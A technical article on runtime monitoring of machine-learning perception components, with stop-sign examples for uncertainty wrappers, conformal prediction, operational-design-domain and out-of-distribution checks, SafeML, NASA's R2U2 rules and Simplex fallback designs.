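A learned predictor can itself be wrong, and its training doesn't limit how often. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that developers who train one model to estimate the errors of another may still have the same problem. An uncertainty wrapper avoids this by counting errors. Kläs and Sembach introduced the idea in 2019, using traffic sign recognition as an example. The wrapper treats the model as a black box and gives each answer an upper bound on its probability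 of being wrong, at a stated confidence level.

Engineers build the wrapper in four steps:

1. They choose quality factors, which are measurable conditions that might affect the model, such as rain, darkness, a dirty lens or motion blur.
2. They train a decision tree on images for which they know these factors and whether the model was right. The tree asks a series of questions, such as whether it is raining harder than 2 mm an hour, and chooses the questions that best separate right answers from wrong ones. Each final group of cases is a leaf.
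3. They run fresh, representative images through the finished tree, count the model's errors in each leaf, and calculate an upper confidence bound from each count.
4. In operation, the wrapper measures the quality factors, finds the matching leaf and reports its bound. A separate scope check, for example by GPS, raises the estimate if the car may be outside the intended area.

The fresh images in the third step are essential, because the tree chose its questions to fit the earlier ones.

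Suppose that one leaf of the stop-sign wrapper holds daytime images with heavy rain. Engineers run 1,000 fresh images of stop signs from this leaf through the model, and it misses two. The observed miss rate is 0.2%. The same calculation as for the whole test gives the upper bound p at 99.9% confidence:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1,000 p (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹ + 499,500 p² (1 − p)⁹⁹⁸ = 0.001.

The solution is p ≈ 0.0112. When the car next drives through heavy rain by day, the wrapper reports that the model would miss a stop sign with a probability of at most about 1.1%. More images bring the bound closer to the observed rate:

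| Stop-sign images in the leaf | Missed signs | Observed miss rate | Upper bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 0.38% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% | 0.25% |

A leaf with too few images cannot have a low bound. A bound of 0.002 at 99.9% confidence requires at least 3,451 images with no misses, according to the formula in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026). A tree with more leaves makes finer distinctions, but each leaf has fewer images, so the bounds are looser.

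This bound is the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson interval. Simpler formulas assume the error count roughly follows a bell curve, which is inaccurate when errors are rare. With no errors in 200 images, for example, the usual formula gives a zero-width interval, which implies that the model never fails. *CORE-RL* (2026) calls such approximations strictly unsafe for critical reliability guarantees. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) also rejects a better approximation, the Wilson interval, because it can still be too narrow in small samples.

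The confidence level applies to each leaf separately. With 40 leaves at 99.9%, the chance that at least one bound is too low may be as high as 4%. Engineers who need all the bounds to hold at the same time must set a stricter level for each leaf.

In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel give three examples in which the model reports a 50 km/h speed limit and the wrapper bounds the probability of error with 99.99% confidence. The bound is 0.2% for a dry location in Germany and 1.7% for the same place in rain of 7 mm an hour. For a location in New York, outside the intended scope, the bound is 100%, so the wrapper offers no assurance.

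*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to a series of images of the same sign. The model misclassified 7.89% of single images of German traffic signs. Taking a majority vote over the images so far reduced this to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% after ten images. The wrapper's tree could also use the history of the series, such as the share of earlier answers that agreed with the current vote. For 65.9% of cases, it gave an upper bound of 0.72% on the probability of error, at 99.9% confidence. This was the lowest bound, and it is still above the stop-sign target of 0.2%, though it covers only choosing the wrong kind of sign, not missing one.

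The experiment also showed that it is dangerous to treat successive images as independent. If each of three images had an 8% chance of error, multiplying these chances would give a 0.05% chance that all three were wrong. In practice, fog or a dirty lens affects the whole series, and the multiplied estimates were highly overconfident. The same dependence weakens the 99.9% figure. The calibration images came from only 392 filmed approaches to signs, each altered in 28 ways, so a leaf contained fewer independent cases than the binomial formula assumes.

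A tree can also give very different bounds to nearly identical cases, such as pedestrians at 14.9 and 15.1 metres when it splits the images at a distance of 15 metres. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* compared the plain tree with five smoother alternatives on simulated images of pedestrians. The best alternative, a random forest that averages many trees, had a slightly better Brier score (0.119 against 0.122, where lower is better). But its overconfidence was 0.059, while the plain tree's was below 0.000001. The plain tree therefore seems the better choice for a safety monitor, despite its abrupt steps.

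The tree's estimates depend on the quality factors it is given. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* describes wrappers for a model that identifies types of blood cell, which gave better estimates when the tree could also use the model's own answer. This should matter for stop signs too, since "sign" and "no sign" answers are wrong for different reasons. But all images in a leaf get the same bound, so the estimate is still an average, though over a narrower group of images than the overall test. If no quality factor records whether a branch hides part of the sign, an image with a half-hidden sign on a clear day gets the same low bound as any other clear image.

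### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability. For the stop-sign component, the set can be {sign}, {no sign} or both. A set with both answers means the method cannot exclude either, and a monitor can treat this as an alarm. Engineers choose an error level α, and the method guarantees that the probability that the set contains the true answer, called the coverage, is at least 1 − α. The split version needs only a trained model and n labelled calibration images not used for training.

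For each calibration image, engineers calculate a nonconformity score, which is high when the model did badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the model's score for the true answer. They sort these values and take the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. This value, q, is the threshold. For a new image, the set contains every answer whose nonconformity score would be at most q.

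Suppose that α is 0.1 and that nine calibration images gave the following results:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the true answer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Nonconformity | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The position is ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, so q is 0.70, and the set contains every answer with a model score of at least 0.30. A clear image with scores of 0.97 for "sign" and 0.03 for "no sign" produces the set {sign}. A hazy image with scores of 0.36 and 0.64 produces a set with both answers, although the model alone would have answered "no sign". An image with scores of 0.10 and 0.90 produces {no sign}, and if the image does show a sign, the component misses the sign without a warning.

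The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the nine others, each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest nonconformity score. The true answer falls outside the set only if the new image has the highest score, which has a probability of one in ten. The images must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad or its scores are uncalibrated, but a bad model gives sets with both answers more often. Engineers can also turn the nonconformity scores into p-values, which help limit false alarms when several monitors work together.

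The 90% figure is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new images. If the nine calibration images happen to be unusually easy, q will be too low. In this example, the chance that the actual coverage is below 80% is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. An uncertainty wrapper uses its confidence level to limit the risk from an unrepresentative calibration set, but basic conformal prediction does not.

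Coverage is also averaged over images with and without stop signs. If only one image in 100 shows a stop sign, the sets could leave out "sign" for all of the stop-sign images and still have 99% coverage. To meet a safety target for missed signs, engineers should therefore set the threshold for "sign" using only stop-sign images. A target miss rate of 0.002 requires at least 499 of these images, and with exactly 499 there is still about a 13% chance that the true miss rate is above 0.004.

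To have 99.99% confidence in the target, engineers need at least 4,601 stop-sign images and must use the highest nonconformity score as the threshold. An ordinary test at that confidence level needs just as many images, and the model must detect the sign in every one. Conformal prediction allows a weaker model to meet the target by giving both answers more often. However, a single almost invisible sign among the 4,601 could lower the required model score so far that nearly every image without a sign causes an alarm.

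### Conformal runway detection

Zouzou and colleagues applied the method to boxes around runways. In a camera-based landing system, software crops the image to the detected box and then looks for the runway's corners, so a box that cuts off part of the runway can spoil the position estimate. The researchers trained two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on synthetic aerial images and measured how far each edge of a predicted box fell short of the true edge. The conformal threshold then determines how far to move each edge outwards. Because any of the four edges could fall short, they divided the permitted error rate, α, by four. With α = 0.3, each edge could fall short in at most 7.5% of cases.

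The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, depending on the detector and on whether the margin was fixed in pixels or proportional to the box. This exceeded the 70% target, probably because dividing the error by four is conservative. The margin averaged between 7 and 12 pixels per edge. Without enlargement, both detectors scored above 96% on the usual measure, which requires only that the predicted box overlap the true one enough. When Zouzou and colleagues also required the box to contain the whole runway, the scores were about 1%. Enlargement raised them to between 53% and 57%.

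The experiment confirms that the method can achieve its guaranteed average on an aviation task, but 70% is far too low for landing an aircraft. A smaller α would require larger boxes, and eventually the crop would include too much background to help find the corners. The guarantee also applies only to runways that the detector has found.

### Fog, night and changing conditions

Coverage depends on the mix of conditions, as a test's miss rate does. If the sets contain the true answer for 93.3% of clear images but only 60% of foggy ones, overall coverage is the promised 90% when one image in ten is foggy. It drops to about 77% in a month when half the images are foggy.

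*CUBICS* (2026) addresses this problem by estimating a detector's performance separately for each situation. In fog at dawn or dusk, the expected probability of safe performance was only 0.25, a weakness that the pooled estimate hid. The method also reports how uncertain each estimate is, so engineers can tell whether the detector is known to be weak in a situation or there are too few test images of it. The first case calls for a better model or a narrower ODD, and the second calls for more testing.

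An uncertainty wrapper divides cases in a similar way through its leaves, and engineers can calibrate conformal sets separately for each condition. In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods and combined them. The wrapper gave the most reliable probabilities for single answers, which conformal prediction was not designed to provide. For sets of answers, the combination adapted best to individual cases and came closest to the target coverage within particular conditions. No method can guarantee the coverage for each individual image without further assumptions, so engineers still have to decide which conditions to separate.

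Separate calibration also helps when the weather changes. If fog becomes more common, more images fall into the foggy leaf, but the bound for that leaf still holds as long as the fog resembles the fog in the calibration data. A single conformal threshold for all images loses its guarantee as soon as the proportions change. Zouzou and colleagues mention variants that remain valid under limited shifts or small deliberate changes to an image, but these assume a limit on how large the changes are.

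Neither method protects against a change that the quality factors do not measure. A faulty rain sensor can send images taken in rain to the leaf for dry conditions. If Germany redesigned its stop sign, clean new signs on a bright day would fall into the leaf with the lowest bound, even if the model recognized none of them.

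## Detect inputs the component was not built for

Engineers can detect some changes without using the model's output, by checking whether the component is operating in the conditions it was built for. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks those conditions against written rules, such as a speed limit or a map boundary. An out-of-distribution detector learns from the training data what ordinary inputs look like and raises an alarm when a new input differs too much from them.

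### Written rules

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of check on a drone standing in for an air taxi. A learned detector searches images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing pad, and the aircraft must not land if anyone is there. The detector's ODD covers altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10 degrees of straight down, and positions inside marked areas of an airfield. These limits are needed because a person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed blurs the picture, tilt changes a person's outline, and trees, cars and houses replace the plain background beyond the airfield.

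The aircraft may fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, so it can be flying normally while the detector is outside its ODD. Checking the rules also requires data from sources other than the camera. For example, satellite positioning gives the height above a mathematical model of the Earth, so the altitude monitor subtracts the terrain height, which it reads from a map.

Half of the twelve test flights broke at least one rule on purpose, with mannequins in place of people. In a labelled sample of 587 images from all the flights, the detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In the images within the ODD, these figures rose to 87% and 96%. The gain would be smaller in normal service, where fewer flights would break the rules. The detector still missed 13% of the mannequins in images that complied with every rule, and an ODD monitor would not warn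 of those misses.

Dario and colleagues list as an advantage that engineers can verify the monitor like conventional software, because its rules are explicit. But the monitor can check a rule only if a sensor measures the relevant condition. Their ODD for runway detection required clear daylight with no fog or rain. The data set recorded the aircraft's position and attitude but not the weather, so the monitor could check only position and attitude. When they added fog, blur or noise to the images, the recorded position stayed the same, so the monitor could not react.

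A car that detects stop signs would need a GPS receiver to check that it is in Germany, as well as a rain sensor, a light sensor and some way to measure fog. *Domain Transfer of ODD Monitoring from Aviation to Automotive* (Jünger, Torens and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of fog. The allowed range for one quantity may also have to depend on another, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) definition of an ODD permits. For example, the stop-sign component might be approved for 80 km/h on a dry day but only 50 km/h in rain.

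### Ranges for four image properties

Some problems appear only in the image. To detect them, Torens and colleagues built a simple out-of-distribution detector from four properties, each expressed as a number between 0 and 1. They chose these properties after interviewing experts on machine perception.

| Property | Calculation | What an extreme value may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Convert the image to grey and divide the average pixel value by 255 | Too little or too much exposure |
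| Saturation | Divide the average colour saturation by 255 | Haze |
| Entropy | Measure how evenly the pixels spread over the 256 grey levels | Low contrast |
| Edges | Apply a filter that highlights sudden changes between neighbouring pixels, and take the share of pixels with a filtered value of at least 25 | Blur |

The formula for entropy is

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), summed over the grey levels i,

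where p(i) is the share of pixels at level i. Dividing H by its maximum of 8 puts it on the scale from 0 to 1. An image that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 1. If fog squeezed the same scene into 32 equally common levels, H would be 5 and the entropy would fall to 0.625.

Engineers build the detector by calculating the four numbers for every training image and fitting a curve to the values of each property. They then choose cut-offs beyond which the training data holds too few images to justify trust in the model. In operation, the simplest version raises an alarm if any of the four values lies beyond its cut-offs. Dario and colleagues, who reused the method for runways, give 1% as an example of how much to cut off. If each property's cut-offs exclude 1% of ordinary images, the four together reject between 1% and 4%, depending on how much the excluded images overlap. Even at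 1%, a camera that takes ten pictures a second would trigger a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

Checking each property against its own range also misses unusual combinations. Suppose that brighter training images usually have more edges, with a correlation of 0.8. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both is fairly ordinary. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in brightness but 1.5 below in edges is much rarer, although each value alone is acceptable. Torens and colleagues judge all four properties together using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlation. It is about 1.6 for the first image and 4.7 for the second.

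On the last flight, Torens and colleagues put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a fault that blurs the image. Brightness, saturation and entropy were much the same as on the other flights. The edge value never rose above 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 on the flights within the ODD, so any limit between these values would have separated the two groups. This is encouraging for a check that needs so little computing, but it covers only one kind of blur on one flight, and the detector would have missed the blur if the experts had not suggested measuring edges.

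Brightness, saturation, entropy and edges do not describe what is in the picture, so a redesigned stop sign on a bright day could have ordinary values for all four. Ferreira and colleagues give the similar examples of an overturned truck and of pedestrians in winter clothes when the model was trained on summer images. Researchers use more elaborate methods to detect changes of content. One method trains a network to compress and rebuild ordinary images and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning. Another describes each image with a large general-purpose vision network and estimates how common such descriptions are in the training data. These detectors are also learned components, so engineers have to test them as such. Dario and colleagues exclude detectors that read the monitored model's internal values, because an anomaly there may come from the model rather than the input.

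### SafeML

A single image may look ordinary even when conditions have changed. SafeML, which Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore compares a group of recent inputs with the training data. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)*, from a German institute that helped to develop it, describes a design phase and a runtime phase, which come down to four steps:

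1. Before release, engineers choose measurable features of the inputs and store how the training images are distributed over each feature.
2. In operation, the monitor collects recent inputs until it has enough for a reliable comparison.
3. It calculates a statistical distance between the recent inputs and the training data.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system disregards the model's output or takes some other planned action, such as alerting an operator.

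Suppose the feature is brightness, rounded to one decimal place, and the last 50 images come from a drive towards a low sun. The table gives the share of images at or below each brightness level.

| Brightness | Training images | Last 50 images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| 0.4 | 35% | 4% | 31 points |
| 0.5 | 65% | 20% | 45 points |
| 0.6 | 90% | 52% | 38 points |
| 0.7 | 100% | 84% | 16 points |
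| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, in this example 0.45. Another common choice, the Wasserstein distance, is the area between them. Here, it is the sum of the gaps times the step of 0.1, which gives 0.14. That is also how much brighter the recent images are on average.

A gap of 0.45 is strong evidence of a change, because if the 50 images were a random sample from the training conditions, the largest gap would exceed about 0.19 at most one time in 20. With only five images, the corresponding limit would be about 0.56, so a gap of 0.45 could easily be chance.

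Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, calculated how many inputs a reliable comparison needs on simulated driving data. A standard calculation gave 120, and their own method, which makes fewer assumptions about the data, gave 140. At ten images a second, 140 images take 14 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 190 metres and could pass a stop sign. Some monitors update a running total of evidence with each input instead of waiting for a fixed number. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024), one such monitor, designed for changes in brightness, needed about 18 images on average to raise an alarm, and two designed for other changes needed about 23 and 29. This is faster but still too slow for a sign that first comes into view a second or two before the junction.

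One image in a window of 50 can move the cumulative share by at most 0.02, so a lone stop sign of an unknown design would hardly affect the distance. Successive video frames are also not a random sample. In a long tunnel, all 50 images are dark, so the distance is large even if the training data contained plenty of tunnels. Engineers would have to set the threshold using real sequences of frames, or compare each window with training images from similar places. SafeML is better suited to detecting lasting conditions, such as fog or a dirty lens, than to judging a single answer.

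Farhad and colleagues also use the distance to estimate how often the model is wrong. They mix images the model gets right with images it gets wrong in known proportions, measure the distance for each mixture, and fit a curve that relates distance to error. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* applies a version of this to a classifier for German traffic signs. The developers calibrated the estimate with 1,500 batches of 50 images, which they had damaged to different degrees with effects such as blur and fog. The estimated error rate was between 0 and 0.11 for ten new batches of traffic signs, and between 0.88 and 1 for ten batches of house numbers.

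House numbers are an easy test, because a classifier that knows only traffic signs cannot be right about them. The developers ran a harder test on a person detector. The method's error estimates were 0.01 to 0.15 on everyday photographs from COCO and 0.43 to 0.47 on street scenes from Cityscapes, a driving data set. The developers do not report how many people the detector missed on Cityscapes, so the figures show that the scenes look different but not that the detector is wrong nearly half the time. An estimate of 0 does not mean that the model makes no errors, because the method assigns 0 whenever the distance is smaller than any in the calibration data.

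Although SafeML can work on the images alone, this demonstration used values from the classifier's next-to-last layer. This reduces computation, but if the classifier doesn't distinguish between an old and a new stop sign, those values may not show the difference.

### Unusual is not the same as wrong

Guérin and colleagues' objection, that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error, applies even to a perfect detector of unusual inputs. Some invented numbers for 10,000 stop signs show its force:

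| Images | Model finds the sign | Model misses the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 ordinary | 9,450 | 50 |
| 500 unusual | 400 | 100 |

A detector that rejects all 500 unusual images and nothing else catches 100 of the 150 misses. Four out of five of its alarms are false, because the model generalised successfully to the other 400 images. The 50 misses on ordinary images remain, and they make up 0.5% of all signs, well above the target of 0.2%. Improving the detector cannot catch them, since it already separates ordinary from unusual images perfectly.

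The balance depends on the model and the conditions. The drone's detector missed 13% of the mannequins within its ODD, so failures on ordinary inputs can be common. In Zimmermann and colleagues' test on everyday photographs, monitors that flag unusual internal values barely increased the share of people found. Ferreira and colleagues, who include all four researchers behind the objection, still want tests to cover every kind of unusual input that a safety analysis identifies, because a monitor that works in fog may fail on an unknown object.

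Unfamiliar inputs still matter to a safety argument because the upper bound on the miss rate comes from a test on certain kinds of image. If the car meets snow and the test contained none, the bound does not apply, even if the model recognises every sign. An out-of-distribution alarm is therefore best understood as a warning that the test evidence does not cover the input. EASA's guidance, as Torens and colleagues quote it, similarly calls for monitoring that inputs stay within the range and distribution for which the developers guarantee the component's performance. On this view, the 400 alarms in the example result from testing the model on too few snowy images, and developers can reduce them by collecting such images, testing the model on them and widening the detector's ranges.

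Recent work tends to separate the two purposes. Dario and colleagues (2026) reserve out-of-distribution monitoring for inputs that are within the ODD but unlike the training data, and leave errors on ordinary inputs to monitors that examine the model. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) distinguishes three questions: whether an input is different, whether the predictions are reliable, and how the detector behaves under the current conditions. A detector that reports every object with a score above 0.5 may find most signs on a clear day and far fewer in fog. The method uses one unlabelled image to estimate how the rates of missed objects and false alarms would change with the threshold. In a controlled trial, its thresholds were as good as those from a lookup table that was given the true conditions. The system could then lower the threshold in fog instead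 of rejecting every foggy image. However, the method relies on the detector's internal values, so it lacks the independence that makes a check on the input attractive.

### Measuring a detector of the unknown

Whatever the purpose of the detector, an assessor will want to know how often it gives false alarms and how much it misses. Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate because they have plenty of ordinary images. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, apply the conformal method to this problem. Engineers run the detector on n ordinary images that played no part in building it, and record how unusual each one appears. For a new image, they calculate

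p = (1 + number of the n images that appear at least as unusual) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 ordinary images appear at least as unusual as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever p is 0.01 or less will reject at most 1% of ordinary images on average. As with conformal prediction sets, an unlucky calibration set can make the true rate higher, so Novello and colleagues describe a stricter correction that makes the limit hold for the particular calibration set used, at a chosen confidence level.

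Engineers have no representative sample of all unfamiliar inputs from which to estimate the detection rate. This is called the one-class problem, because only the familiar class supplies data. In the usual benchmark, as Novello and colleagues describe it, researchers choose two data sets with no labels in common and treat one as familiar and the other as unfamiliar. The resulting detection rate applies only to the second data set. In Fraunhofer IESE's two demonstrations, a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged all ten batches of house numbers and none of the ten batches from Cityscapes. Engineers could not use either result to estimate how often the check would flag a redesigned stop sign.

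The overall detection rate is the sum

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …,

where each d is the detection rate for one kind of unfamiliar input and each w is that kind's share of all unfamiliar inputs. Testers can measure d for fog or for house numbers. They do not know most of the shares, and they cannot complete the list, because it includes things nobody has thought of. Kläs and colleagues take the same difficulty into account when they count every use outside the scope as a failure.

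One response is to make the list more realistic. Benchmarks for automated driving now include real images of fog, night, rain, snow and lost cargo on the road, as well as Indian streets for models trained on European ones. These are much closer to what a car will encounter than images of house numbers. If fleet records also show how often each condition occurs, engineers can estimate how many cases of the known kinds the detector will catch. For the rest of the list, they should still assume a detection rate of zero.

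Simple rules largely avoid this problem. If a GPS check has to detect any position outside Germany, engineers know exactly what it must detect and can test it at as many foreign positions as they like. They can also set the boundary 100 metres inside the real border, so that small positioning errors cause false alarms rather than missed detections. After about 9,200 independent tests without a failure, they could be 99.99% confident that the check detects at least 99.9% of foreign positions, provided the tests included streets and tunnels with poor reception.

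The GPS check makes the failure target easier to meet. Suppose 0.05% of the stop signs a car encounters are outside the component's scope, 0.04% because they are abroad and 0.01% for other reasons. With the check, at most 0.00004% of the signs encountered are foreign and trigger no warning, and little more than 0.01% are out of scope for any reason and trigger no warning. An image-based detector might also catch some of the remaining cases, but engineers cannot justify subtracting them from this figure.

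### Tesla's visibility check

Fog, glare and dust are well-known conditions, so developers can measure how well a monitor detects them. A US investigation concerns a Tesla monitor that may not have detected them reliably. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires driver supervision. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

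NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 2.4 million vehicles in October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the first stage. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began to develop an update to FSD's check for these conditions in June 2024. It concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

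Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the crashes alone, because that also requires knowing how often the cameras were impaired and how often the check reacted in time. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, asks Tesla for much of the missing information: the thresholds of two versions of the check, their counts of correct and false alarms and of correct and missed detections, and the number of test cases with fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, and which conditions the system cannot recognise.

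NHTSA also asked about changes Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false visibility alarms and the needless braking they cause. It wants to know whether these changes made the system miss more real cases, as raising an alarm threshold generally does. A notice from NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for this request to 23 September because Tesla needed more time to gather the studies that support the changes. As of that notice, in August 2026, the engineering analysis was still under way and the defect was still an allegation.

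## Add a check that does not depend on the model

Glare that hides a stop sign from the model may also hide it from a monitor that examines the same image. Engineers therefore look for other evidence, such as the known size of a sign, images from a moment earlier, a map or a laser scanner. These checks help most when they fail on different occasions from the model, but this is hard to establish, even when separate teams build the model and the check around different sensors.

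### Rules about size, position and time

A plausibility rule compares the model's answer with what is physically possible. Suppose that stop signs are 0.9 metres wide and that the camera's focal length is equivalent to 1,000 pixels. A sign at a distance of d metres then appears

1,000 × 0.9 / d = 900 / d

pixels wide, or 30 pixels at 30 metres. If the model draws a box 90 pixels wide around an object that a laser scanner places 30 metres away, the object is 2.7 metres wide and may well be a picture of a sign on an advertisement. A similar rule could reject a sign eight metres above the road.

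These rules catch false reports but not missed signs, because a missed sign has no box to measure. A rule about consistency over time can catch some misses. At 50 km/h, a car whose camera takes ten images a second moves 1.4 metres between images, so a sign that was 30 metres away in one image should be 28.6 metres away in the next and look slightly larger. If the model reports the sign in five images and then loses it before the car has passed it, the rule can raise an alarm. It gives no warning if the model misses the sign in every image, which can easily happen because, as Groß and colleagues found, fog or a dirty lens affects a whole series of images.

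A map does not depend on the camera. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction and the model reports none, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down. Temporary roadworks signs are probably missing from the map, so it cannot help with those.

### NASA's runway centreline tracker

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) shows how much such rules can do. Its example is a system that steers an uncrewed aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network takes images from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple controller then turns the front wheel. All the experiments ran in a flight simulator.

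A separate program, R2U2, checks rules while the aircraft moves. *R2U2*, an overview of this tool, lists the parts engineers can use to build a rule: sensor filters, true-or-false tests, formulas about time, and networks of probabilities. By 2024 the tracker had 28 rules. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) gives them all in full. The table gives examples from both papers.

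| Rule | What a violation may indicate |
|---|---|
| While taxiing, the speed stays between 0 and 5 metres per second | A fault in the aircraft or its controller |
| The estimated heading error stays within 10 degrees, apart from lapses of under 2 seconds | A wrong estimate or a real swerve |
| No more than three such lapses occur in 20 seconds | An unreliable network |
| The estimates neither freeze nor jump about | A stuck camera or a confused network |
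| An aircraft near the right edge does not keep pointing further right for 10 seconds | The aircraft is about to leave the runway |
| The aircraft reaches the end of the runway within about five minutes | Something is wrong that the other rules missed |

The rule about the right edge has the form

not H₁₀(c > θ and h > 0),

where c is the estimated distance to the right of the centreline, h is the heading error to the right, θ is a limit, and H₁₀ means "throughout the last ten seconds". If the aircraft is beyond the limit and points outwards for nine seconds but then turns back, the monitor stays silent. A tenth second would trigger the alarm. Most of the rules tolerate short lapses in this way because, according to He and Schumann, there would otherwise be too many false alarms. The tolerance also delays every true alarm, so engineers have to check how far the aircraft can travel in that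 time.

Some rules came from failures in the simulator. The developers had trained one network only on images from nine in the morning, and it stopped working in the afternoon, when the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway. The monitor now allows the tracker to operate only between 9:00 and 14:30. Dirt on the lens was harmless in most places but dangerous near the horizon and close to the front wheel, so the monitor calculates a risk from the dirt's position. If the dirt is in a dangerous place, the system switches to another network that is less accurate overall but less sensitive to dirt.

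Many of the rules use the network's own estimates, so they are less independent than they look. If the network kept estimating small, plausible distances from the centreline while the aircraft drifted towards the grass, those estimates would satisfy the limit, the jump rule and the edge rule. Only information from outside the network could reveal the error. The monitor compares some signals with satellite navigation, but He and Schumann treat the satellite data as unverified too. Both papers are a good guide to writing such rules, but neither reports how many of the tracker's failures the rules caught, so they do not show how well the rules work.

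Each rule gives a yes or a no, and one fault may violate several rules. A Bayesian network can combine the results into a probability for each possible cause. Suppose the lens is dirty in 1% of runs. The estimates jump about in 80% of runs with dirt and 5% of runs without it, so seeing them jump about raises the probability of dirt from 1% to about 14%. If the monitor also finds a dark patch, which appears in 90% of runs with dirt and 2% of runs without it, the probability rises to about 88%. This calculation assumes that the two symptoms occur independently of each other, both among runs with dirt and among runs without it.

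R2U2 could already do such calculations in 2022, but He and colleagues had not yet used them for the tracker. In *Beyond Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, Kulkarni and Schumann have since described a diagnostic system that combines the two kinds of reasoning. R2U2 checks how long, how often and in what order things happen, and an ordinary Bayesian network then infers the likely cause. Keeping time out of the probability calculation avoids much of the computation needed by networks that model time directly.

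### A second sensor or a second model

Engineers can go further and build a whole second channel, with its own sensor and program. For stop signs, a laser scanner can find a flat plate on a post without machine learning, but at a distance it probably returns too few points to show whether the plate is an octagon. Ferreira and colleagues note that machine learning is the only way to solve some essential perception tasks. A second channel that recognises stop signs is therefore likely to be another learned model, perhaps with a different design and different training images, and it will also miss some signs.

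A check can be simpler than the model if it answers a simpler question. For example, a program can detect whether something solid is in the car's path without identifying the object. It can group the laser measurements by geometry alone, and engineers can analyse such a program much more thoroughly than a neural network.

### The Simplex design

In Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, the simple channel can take over. A complex controller, which nobody can verify, normally runs the system. A simple, verified controller can keep the system safe only within a certain region, so a monitor tracks how close the system is to the edge of that region and switches to the simple controller before the system crosses it. The ASTM standard F3269 recommends a similar arrangement for aircraft, and NASA's tracker follows it.

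Perception Simplex applies the idea to obstacle detection. A classical program processes laser measurements, and its developers have proved that it detects every obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. If the learned detector misses such an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car.

The inequality also gives a safe speed. With the invented values k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the program is certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high from 30 metres away. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, its speed v must satisfy

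0.5v + v²/12 ≤ 30,

which allows about 16 metres per second, or 58 km/h. Above that speed the program may still detect the obstacle, but the guarantee no longer covers the stop.

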